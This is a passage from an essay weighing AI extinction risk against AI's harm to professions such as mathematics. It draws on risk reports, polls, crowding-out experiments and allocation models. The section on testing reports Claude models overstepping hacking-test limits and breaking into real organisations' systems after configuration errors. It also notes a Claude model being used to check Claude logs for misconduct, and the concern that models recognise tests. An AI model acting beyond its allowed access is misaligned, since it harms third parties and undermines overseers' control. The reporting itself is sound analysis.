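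People close to the technology can get carried away, which is a better reason to doubt Hubinger's post than the suspicion that it was marketing. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Some readers took the post as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. A company might like investors to think its product is immensely powerful, but Hubinger also admits there is no plan for controlling it, which would be odd in an advertisement.

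Axios points out that inside an AI company, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That makes the number less precise but not much more comforting, since people would not board an aircraft if Boeing's head of safety were enormously uncertain whether it would crash.

### What happened when people tested the models

Evidence about existing systems is easier to check. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The report argues that the models probably couldn't do much serious harm in secret, that they probably had no severe hidden misalignment, and that Anthropic would probably limit the damage if they did misbehave. Anthropic rated this risk "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the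 previous rating was "very low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

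Their reason matters more than the rating. If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do great harm, the risk will rise as they improve unless the other layers get stronger. This is also why Hubinger could call today's risk low and still fear the next decade.

In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with access to much more of Anthropic's private data. It covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can keep it safe. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

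Meanwhile, some models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all from hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

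Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. That search missed some records, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. The company then searched 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else as serious. The second search was thorough, but it relied on a Claude model to detect misconduct by Claude models.

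The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case in which it set Claude Mythos 5 a contest to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

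The figure of nine out of 43, about 21 per cent, is how often models overstepped the limits of a hacking test with the safeguards off, and nobody can convert it into a chance of extinction. None of these models tried to kill anyone or take control of a country, and we have no evidence that they could have. The incidents do show that a capable model can do damage nobody asked for, that a simple human error can let it out, and that its makers may take months to notice.

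One way to use this evidence is to split the catastrophe into steps. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that companies will soon build AI able to overpower humanity, a 20 per cent chance that such a system would try to, and a 10 per cent chance that people would then fail to stop it. Her overall estimate is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 per cent.

After reading about the incidents, she might raise the second figure to 30 per cent and the third to 20, which would bring her estimate to 3 per cent. Someone who had always expected careless testing and reckless models would have no reason to change his estimate.

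### Five routes to extinction

That calculation covers only an AI that turns against people. Tsimerman, the medallist who now works on AI safety, has set out a wider range of possibilities with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort every event in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, meant to kill:

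- **Nobody.** Robots take over nearly all work and then most political power. Solar panels replace farmland because machines need electricity and not food, and people starve. This is gradual disempowerment taken to its end.
- **States.** Countries hand their borders to fleets of drones with fixed rules for retaliation. One violation triggers another until the machines are fighting a war that no leader can stop.
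- **Institutions.** Robotics companies grow strong enough to fight governments. One of them releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff.
- **Individuals.** A small group that wants humanity dead gets AI to help.
- **AI itself.** The system has the intention to kill.

Critch and Tsimerman's list is complete because of how they drew it up. Either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and they can put any case that fits two headings under the earlier one. That makes the list a good answer to people who ask how AI could kill everyone, but it isn't evidence that AI will. The stories may even mislead, since vivid details make a story more believable but less probable.

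Still, the risks add up. If each of the five had an independent 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 4.9 per cent, so a sceptic about catastrophe has to doubt all of them. METR's October review and the hacking incidents bear mostly on the danger from AI itself and provide little evidence about drone wars. On small groups with pathogens, the commentary on Anthropic's report mentions a disclosure that one of the company's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that nobody there noticed for eleven months.

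### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can meaningfully quantify these dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use them. Invention can be quick, but adoption is slow because organisations, laws and habits take time to change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

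This gives them an answer to the fear of misaligned AI. Before anyone lets a system run a power grid, it has to work reliably in less important jobs. A system that followed instructions so literally that it would destroy humanity to make paperclips would fail at those jobs first, so nobody would give it more important ones. To protect against criminals, they would rather strengthen defences than try to keep powerful models out of people's hands. Email filters, for example, stop fraud whoever wrote the message.

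The evidence on jobs fits this view fairly well, since AI's successes in mathematics had not brought mass unemployment by late 2026. The hacking incidents fit it in part, since they did limited damage and some of the remedies were ordinary. For instance, the UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

But the incidents also show that slow adoption is little protection against a system that can break into the computers of organisations that haven't adopted it. Nobody had decided to trust Claude with the computers it entered. It got in because it was good at hacking and someone had set up a test wrongly. AI companies also use new models in their own research without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt them, and METR thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed in AI research.

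Another weakness of the idea that a system must first prove itself is that it depends on good conduct on small jobs predicting good conduct on large ones. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its own argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about how long AI will take to transform the economy but still be too relaxed about extinction.

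### How low would the estimate have to be?

The answer depends on what a measure can achieve. In the earlier example, cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one in two million was worth as much as saving 20,000 careers. A measure that removes a certain share of the risk removes less when the risk is small, so for each share there is a level of risk at which careers draw even:

| Share of the risk that the measure removes | Chance of extinction at which the two are equal |
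|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |

If the measure removes a hundredth of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill supposed, the government should put humanity first unless it thinks the risk is practically zero. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is 76 times the break-even level. If the measure removes one part in 10,000, the choice depends on whom the government believes, because the superforecasters' estimate is below the break-even level and the specialists' 3 per cent is well above it. At one part in 100,000, the AI researchers' median of 5 per cent exactly equals the break-even level. That median should count for slightly less, because their question included disempowerment, which people might survive.

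These levels apply only if the government is certain to save the careers. If it had only a one-in-ten chance, each level would be ten times lower.

Someone who agrees with LeCun that the chance of catastrophe is practically zero can put careers first on every line of the table. But to do so on the top line, they must be confident that the chance is below one in 20,000, when some well-informed people have estimated it as high as 99 per cent.

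## Whether the two concerns compete for public attention

People who argue about which concern should come first often assume *crowding out*, meaning that one concern loses attention or support because the other gains it. If crowding out doesn't happen, people can warn about extinction without hurting translators, and mathematicians can defend their profession without distracting anyone from a larger danger.

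### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion towards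 imaginary "powerful digital minds". Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, blames present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring "active harms right now" a privilege that some people don't have.

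Others soon agreed. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. In June 2023, Nature published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology firms. They also thought this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

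These critics were concerned about racist and sexist software, and about badly paid workers, at least as much as about people whom AI might replace. The Future of Life Institute had also considered jobs, asking in its letter whether we should automate them all away, "including the fulfilling ones". Still, anyone who thinks that fear of extinction distracts people from biased software can argue that it also distracts them from lost careers.

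In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Brauner and Chan, who take the danger of extinction seriously, also wanted people to talk about present harms (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023).

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. Each step needs evidence. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case neither caused the other. Technology executives who warn of extinction while arguing that they should regulate themselves could be a distraction. But OpenAI also used agreements to restrict every kind of criticism, including talk of extinction. A company that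 wanted such talk to draw attention away from its other harms would have had no reason to restrict it.

### A trade dispute?

Someone who fears extinction can make the opposite complaint, that talk of jobs makes a grave danger look like an ordinary labour dispute. Governments are used to such disputes and usually respond with a consultation and some money for retraining. A minister who hears about AI mainly from translators and mathematicians might make the employment department responsible for it, although that department has no power over dangerous models.

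Something like this may have happened at the Royal Society, which the Fellows wanted to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf. On 29 October its London headquarters hosted a meeting called "Mathematics in the age of AI", convened by Jon Keating and Ben Green, who had publicised the Fellows' letter. Luckhurst reports that about 300 people packed the room and another 700 attended online. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green opened the meeting by saying that mathematics might have a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat", which, heard on its own, would have suggested that the emergency was about mathematics.

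This is one meeting, though, and its conveners were responding to events in mathematics. Green could reasonably want both a declaration about humanity and a day on the future of his subject. The meeting drew attention away from the larger danger only if the Society would otherwise have done more about that danger, and nobody knows whether it would have.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction charge directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

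Hoes and Gilardi divided people into four groups. One read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. To make the items similar in style, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the manner of the New York Times.

All participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was likely to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They came to think this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. In the third, they asked all three questions.

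The headlines about extinction did change people's minds about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were right, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
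|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

*P* is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. Researchers usually want *P* to be below 0.05.

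Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but it didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger. Calculating from that experiment's unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 gives a plausible range for the true effect on perceived impact, from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. So the headlines may have distracted people slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

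People in every group worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, and they considered job losses among the most pressing harms.

### What one set of headlines can't show

The participants read five items once and answered immediately. Someone who reads about extinction every week for two years might react differently. The participants could also rate every harm highly, because raising one rating didn't require lowering another. Editors have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so they can't give every harm high priority.

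In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, is similarly cautious. It takes the experiments as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals from present problems, but leaves open whether it affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

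The experiments don't settle the trade-dispute complaint either. One group read only about immediate harms, but the article gives effect sizes only for the headlines about extinction.

Newspapers are harder to study than individuals, partly because a concern's share of coverage can fall while the number of stories about it grows. Suppose a paper runs ten stories about AI in a month, eight on jobs and two on extinction. After an alarming resignation, it runs forty in a month, twenty on each. Jobs have fallen from 80 per cent of the paper's AI coverage to 50 per cent, but the number of stories about them has risen from eight to twenty. A critic who looked only at shares would conclude that extinction had crowded out jobs, even though jobs were getting more coverage than before. Jobs would have lost coverage if the paper had still run only ten stories and given five of them to extinction.

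### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have studied whether worries compete, though with threats other than AI. According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more concerned about one threat, they become less concerned about others. Elke Weber's *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) used this hypothesis to help explain why global warming did not frighten people more. One piece of evidence came from farmers on the Argentine Pampas, who worried more about the climate and less about politics when they considered a forecast of unusually dry weather, although the political situation had not changed.

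Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal studied a closer parallel to AI in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012). Concern about the climate fell in the United States and Europe after the 2008 financial crisis, and they argued that the recession was the main reason. If they are right, fear for jobs can reduce concern about a danger to everyone, and fear of losing jobs to AI could reduce concern about extinction in the same way.

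The pandemic allowed a better test, because a frightening new threat reached almost everyone at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom about climate change in April 2019, then surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020. In *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (2021), they reported little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus.

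Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues used surveys and Twitter posts to study worry and attention separately in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). As people's attention to the pandemic rose, their attention to climate change fell. But their worry about climate change did not fall, and those who worried more about the virus tended, if anything, to worry more about the climate too.

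People can stop talking about a threat for months and still fear it. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings measure something closer to worry than to attention, so the critics of 2023 could be right about what people discuss even if they were wrong about what people fear.

AI may also differ from these examples because lost jobs and extinction would both come from the same technology, whereas a virus and a warming climate have separate causes. A story about one AI risk can therefore easily remind readers of the other. The increase in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment fits this, since people who read about extinction also came to think AI was more capable of immediate harm.

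Some evidence suggests that before 2026 neither concern took much attention from the other, because neither received much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's famous statement. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Campaigners for either concern therefore had more attention to gain from those subjects than from the other concern.

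### What Americans tell pollsters

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans said they were worried about both AI's risks to humanity and its harm to professions, but the exact wording of the poll questions matters. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how many Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another poll from that month.

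CBS News (2026) asked whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on the number of jobs" in the country. YouGov (2026) also asked about the number of jobs. Bentley University and Gallup, whose results Semafor reports, asked about jobs over the next decade.

| Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | End of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
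| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | AI destroying humanity | About two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |
| YouGov, February 2026 | Number of jobs | 63% expect fewer, 7% more |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Number of jobs | 65% expect fewer, 18% more |
| Bentley–Gallup, 2026 | Jobs over the next decade | Nearly 80% expect fewer, 6% more |

Americans were asked to predict what will happen to jobs, whereas most of the questions about extinction were about how they feel. The figures of 73 for extinction and 65 for jobs therefore don't show that Americans worry more about extinction. A retired teacher may expect fewer jobs and not mind much. A father who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million may still be very concerned about it, as he would be about any possibility that his children might die.

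Small changes in the question can also change the answers. In a later survey, YouGov found that 41 per cent were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race, fewer than had said so about AI in particular in 2023, even though AI is a technology.

Polls taken at different times offer a rough test of whether one concern crowds out the other. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. If the two fears competed, liberals should now worry less about jobs than conservatives do. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC that found concern about jobs in both parties. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published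 in September, also reports that people worry that AI could harm humans on its own, fear for jobs, and want development slowed but not stopped. The evidence is only suggestive, because these pollsters did not ask the same people the same questions about both fears over several years.

### Which message makes people act?

Because people can worry about something without acting on it, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times.

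Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because they expect this to create public demand for rules that would also reduce that risk. They think people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine a disaster unlike anything in their own lives.

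The test measured only how the four messages ranked against each other. Participants had to call one the least compelling even if all four would have moved them to sign a petition, or none would. Existential risk could therefore come last and still persuade many people. The test also took place almost a year before the resignations, hacking incidents and open letters of 2026, which may have made extinction easier to imagine.

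It also did not measure support for regulation, which is already high. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86 per cent of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Getting people to care enough to act is harder, and messages about jobs may help with that less than their score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but seldom connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

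A larger problem with using jobs to win support for preventing catastrophe is that people who sign a petition because they fear for their jobs will want those jobs protected. A government could satisfy them with a tax on automation or a ban on replacing certain workers, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The Argument, an American magazine, found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common. This is roughly what one would expect if people want to protect workers who are already in trouble, and it doesn't suggest much support for controls on dangerous models.

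Campaigners can avoid making the two concerns compete by naming both and asking for a measure that would help with both. Fortune (2025) describes an open letter against superintelligence whose preamble lists "human economic obsolescence" along with "potential human extinction". Its signatories included Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. This approach works for a halt to superintelligence, which would reduce both dangers, but not for remedies that help with only one.

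### Whom people believe

Naming both concerns may make the speaker somewhat less credible, because a profession that warns of its own decline looks self-interested. Gans, the economist who was unmoved by the medallists' sadness, compared their declaration to librarians' worry that online search would stop people from finding books by browsing the shelves. He suggests that the librarians were right that browsing would decline, and he hasn't been to a library in decades. If mathematicians then say that AI also threatens humanity, a reader like him may suspect them of citing the larger danger to protect their jobs.

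In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the Fellows declared that they had no significant ties to AI companies. This removes the suspicion of company hype, which was Green's worry, but not the suspicion of self-interest. A mathematician paid by OpenAI might gain if the public thinks AI is immensely powerful. One with no ties to the industry doesn't have that motive, but she may still gain if governments slow AI down and her students keep their prospects.

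It was probably still worth making, because a link with AI companies would have put off much of the audience. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

One person can have interests on both sides. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of others but has never paid him. He hopes, though he admits this may be naive, that readers won't dismiss his views on personal grounds. He also leads a group in Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving, which might make people think he is biased towards AI. But he says language models have removed one of the main reasons for the group's work, which gives him more cause to resent AI than to promote it.

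Self-interest makes a warning weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She expects a mathematician with nothing at stake to raise the alarm with probability 90 per cent if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it isn't. On hearing the alarm, she should raise her estimate to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent.

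If she thinks a mathematician who fears for his profession would raise a false alarm 60 per cent of the time, she should raise it only to 14 per cent.

People are more convincing when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. By that standard, the mathematicians best placed to warn about extinction are those who enjoy working with AI or expect to benefit from it. Tao would be a good example, but his work with the industry kept him from signing the Fellows' letter.

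## How to divide limited time, money and legislation

Newspapers can print more about AI's risks to humanity or its harm to professions without cutting back on the other. Ministers have limited working time, budgets and parliamentary sessions, so an hour they spend on one concern can't be spent on the other.

The right guide to dividing limited resources is *marginal value*, the good done by the next hour, pound or page of legislation spent on a concern, rather than the concern's total importance. Suppose a fire brigade has four engines at a burning hospital and none at a burning house. The hospital matters far more, but if a fifth engine couldn't get near it, the brigade should send that engine to the house.

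Marginal value usually falls as effort grows, because sensible people do the most useful things first. An AI company's first ten safety researchers can look for the most obvious dangers, and its thousandth will probably work on something less urgent. A mathematics department should likewise achieve more in its first afternoon on hiring rules than in its twentieth.

### A model of the best division

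Let *x* be the effort a society spends on preventing catastrophe and *y* the effort it spends on protecting occupations. A simple way to represent diminishing returns is to value these efforts at *A*√*x* and *B*√*y*, where *A* and *B* measure how much good a given effort does for each concern. Quadrupling the effort spent on either concern then only doubles the good it does.

The society wants the largest possible total, *A*√*x* + *B*√*y*, from a fixed amount of effort. A little more effort on catastrophe adds value at the rate *A*/(2√*x*), and a little more on occupations adds it at the rate *B*/(2√*y*). If one rate is higher, the society gains by moving an hour towards it. At the best division the rates must therefore be equal:

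*A*/(2√*x*) = *B*/(2√*y*), so *x* : *y* = *A*² : *B*².

If *A* is three times *B*, the best split is 9:1. If *A* is ten times *B*, it is 100:1. Here are some ways to divide 100 hours when *A* is 3 and *B* is 1:

| Hours on catastrophe | Hours on occupations | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 28.3 |
| 75 | 25 | 31.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 30.0 |

Giving occupations nothing wastes about 5 per cent of the value the society could have had, and an equal split wastes about 11 per cent. When *A* is ten times *B*, giving occupations nothing wastes only half a per cent.

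So strict priority is never the best policy in this model, but it is only slightly worse than the best split when one concern is much larger. In the earlier comparison of expected values, one measure did twenty times as much good as another that cost the same. If *A* were likewise twenty times *B*, the best split would be 400:1, which leaves about six minutes of a forty-hour week for jobs, so little that a translator might not notice it.

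If returns don't diminish, the total is *Ax* + *By*, and every hour should go to the larger concern, even if it is only 1 per cent larger. A government could therefore spend nothing on occupations without believing in strict priority, because it might give them a great deal of weight and still find that the next pound always did more good elsewhere.

One person's work is such a small part of the total effort on a problem that it hardly lowers the returns to further work. If her next hour would do more good spent on preventing catastrophe than on protecting professions, most of her later hours probably would too. Many people should therefore specialise, even though society as a whole should usually divide its effort.

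### Where the model misleads

Nothing about AI requires a square root. More generally, the values could be *Ax*ᵏ and *By*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1, and the best ratio of *x* to *y* is then *A*/*B* raised to the power 1/(1 − *k*). The answer changes enormously with how fast returns fall:

| Doubling the effort raises the benefit by | Best split if *A* is 3 times *B* | Best split if *A* is 10 times *B* |
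|---|---|---|
| 15% (*k* = 0.2) | 4:1 | 18:1 |
| 41% (*k* = 0.5) | 9:1 | 100:1 |
| 74% (*k* = 0.8) | 243:1 | 100,000:1 |
| 100% (*k* = 1) | Everything to catastrophe | Everything to catastrophe |

Two ministers could agree that catastrophe matters ten times as much as harm to jobs and still disagree about whether jobs should get a twentieth of the budget or almost nothing, because they expect the benefits of extra spending to diminish at different rates. For AI safety, that rate is even harder to measure than the benefit itself, which is already hard to estimate, so nobody should quote 9:1 or 100:1 as a recommendation.

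The model also describes a society that has not yet put any effort into either concern, but in practice other people already have. Suppose *A* is three times *B* and others have put 900 hours into preventing catastrophe and 25 into protecting occupations. The next hour is worth 3/(2 × 30) = 0.05 if spent on catastrophe and 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1 if spent on occupations, so it does twice as much good on the concern that matters less. The reverse can also happen, so a newcomer has to find out what others are doing before she decides.

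Some work achieves nothing until it is nearly complete. If two campaigns each need 60 hours to get a law passed, a group that splits 100 hours equally between them will probably fail at both. Treaties can be like this, since a limit on AI that binds only half the leading countries may just move development to the other half.

Finally, *A* and *B* differ from person to person. A virologist and a geometry professor with the same values can still do the most good by working on different problems.

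### What mathematicians are best placed to repair

Economists say a person has a *comparative advantage* in a task if she gives up less by doing it than others would. She needn't be the best at it, and someone who is best at every task should still leave some of them to others.

Suppose a mathematician can spend a week either running four useful safety tests on an AI model or writing hiring rules for eight departments, while an engineer can either run three tests or write rules for one department. The mathematician is better at both. But if eight departments need rules, she would give up four tests to spend a week writing them, while the engineer would need eight weeks and give up 24 tests. The mathematician should therefore write the rules and the engineer should run the tests, even if safety matters more.

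Mathematicians run many of the institutions that AI is damaging, including hiring committees, journals and prizes. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met for two days at Harvard to decide what to change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) describes mathematicians as "best placed" to shape research in their subject. It recommends that departments stop placing the most value on being first to prove a result, especially when an AI tool could have found the argument with little work. They should give credit for turning a machine's proof into readable mathematics, and for partial progress that an AI later overtook. For now, departments might also let job applicants leave out research plans, which a new model could make obsolete before the interview.

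An outsider would struggle to do this, because it requires telling a deep explanation from a superficial one. A legislator can't write that judgement into a law, and an AI company has no say in whom a university appoints.

An hour spent on hiring rules is also more valuable now, because a student choosing between proving another theorem and writing a good survey article needs to know which one a committee will reward. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) asks committees to rewrite their job listings for the current hiring season to state which activities they expect to remain valuable, and then to reward those activities. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, wants small journals and conferences to move first because they can decide quickly.

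In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin (2026) also wants the mathematical community to decide the subject's future. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) cite Tao's observation that journals, careers, prizes and doctoral programmes developed when proofs were scarce. Now that proofs are abundant, Brune and van Erven want to reward people for explaining results and exploring the mathematics around them.

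Mathematicians can't fix every problem this way. Universiteit Leiden (2026) warns that they may come to depend on the latest commercial AI and on expensive computing, which would leave poorer researchers behind. New hiring rules won't fund that computing. A department also can't stop a government from deciding that AI has made the department unnecessary. Two scholars pointed the newsletter Understanding AI to a White House report that used AI in mathematics as a case study in arguing for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions.

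The argument that professors should work on their own profession is also suspiciously comfortable for them. It holds only while there is useful work that others can't do. The Harvard meeting took 64 working days in total, about three months of one person's time. Carrying out its recommendations will take far longer, but probably won't take up a whole profession's time.

Mathematicians may also have an advantage in warning the public, as Green argued. Signing a letter takes ten minutes, so it takes little time away from reforming a journal. But additional signatures soon add little. The 42 Fellows' signatures made news, but a reader who ignored those and the 500 that followed is unlikely to be persuaded by one more.

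### Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

Jacob Tsimerman chose to work on the risk of catastrophe. On 23 July 2026, at a press conference for the new Fields medallists, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. According to the Wall Street Journal article *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), he took leave from the University of Toronto and hopes to study AI using the methods that mathematicians use to verify proofs. He had already stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure that mathematics had a future.

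The move drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* ("The future of mathematics"). BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The joke is an argument from comparative advantage: a great number theorist who does ordinary safety work wastes a rare talent.

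It assumes that his talent for number theory will stay valuable. Tsimerman, then 38, said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he was confident AI would "very shortly" become far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. If machines overtake him in three years, he gives up about three years of research that only people like him could have done, but he may be giving up thirty if Yu Deng, who won the medal alongside him, is right that AI will help mathematicians and not replace them. Because Tsimerman is pessimistic about his profession, he can expect to give up much less by leaving it.

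His skill might also carry over, since mathematicians can prove that a program does what its specification requires, and such proofs would be very welcome in AI. But someone must first write the specification, and nobody has a precise definition of a model that won't harm humanity, while a number theorist is used to problems that other people have already stated clearly.

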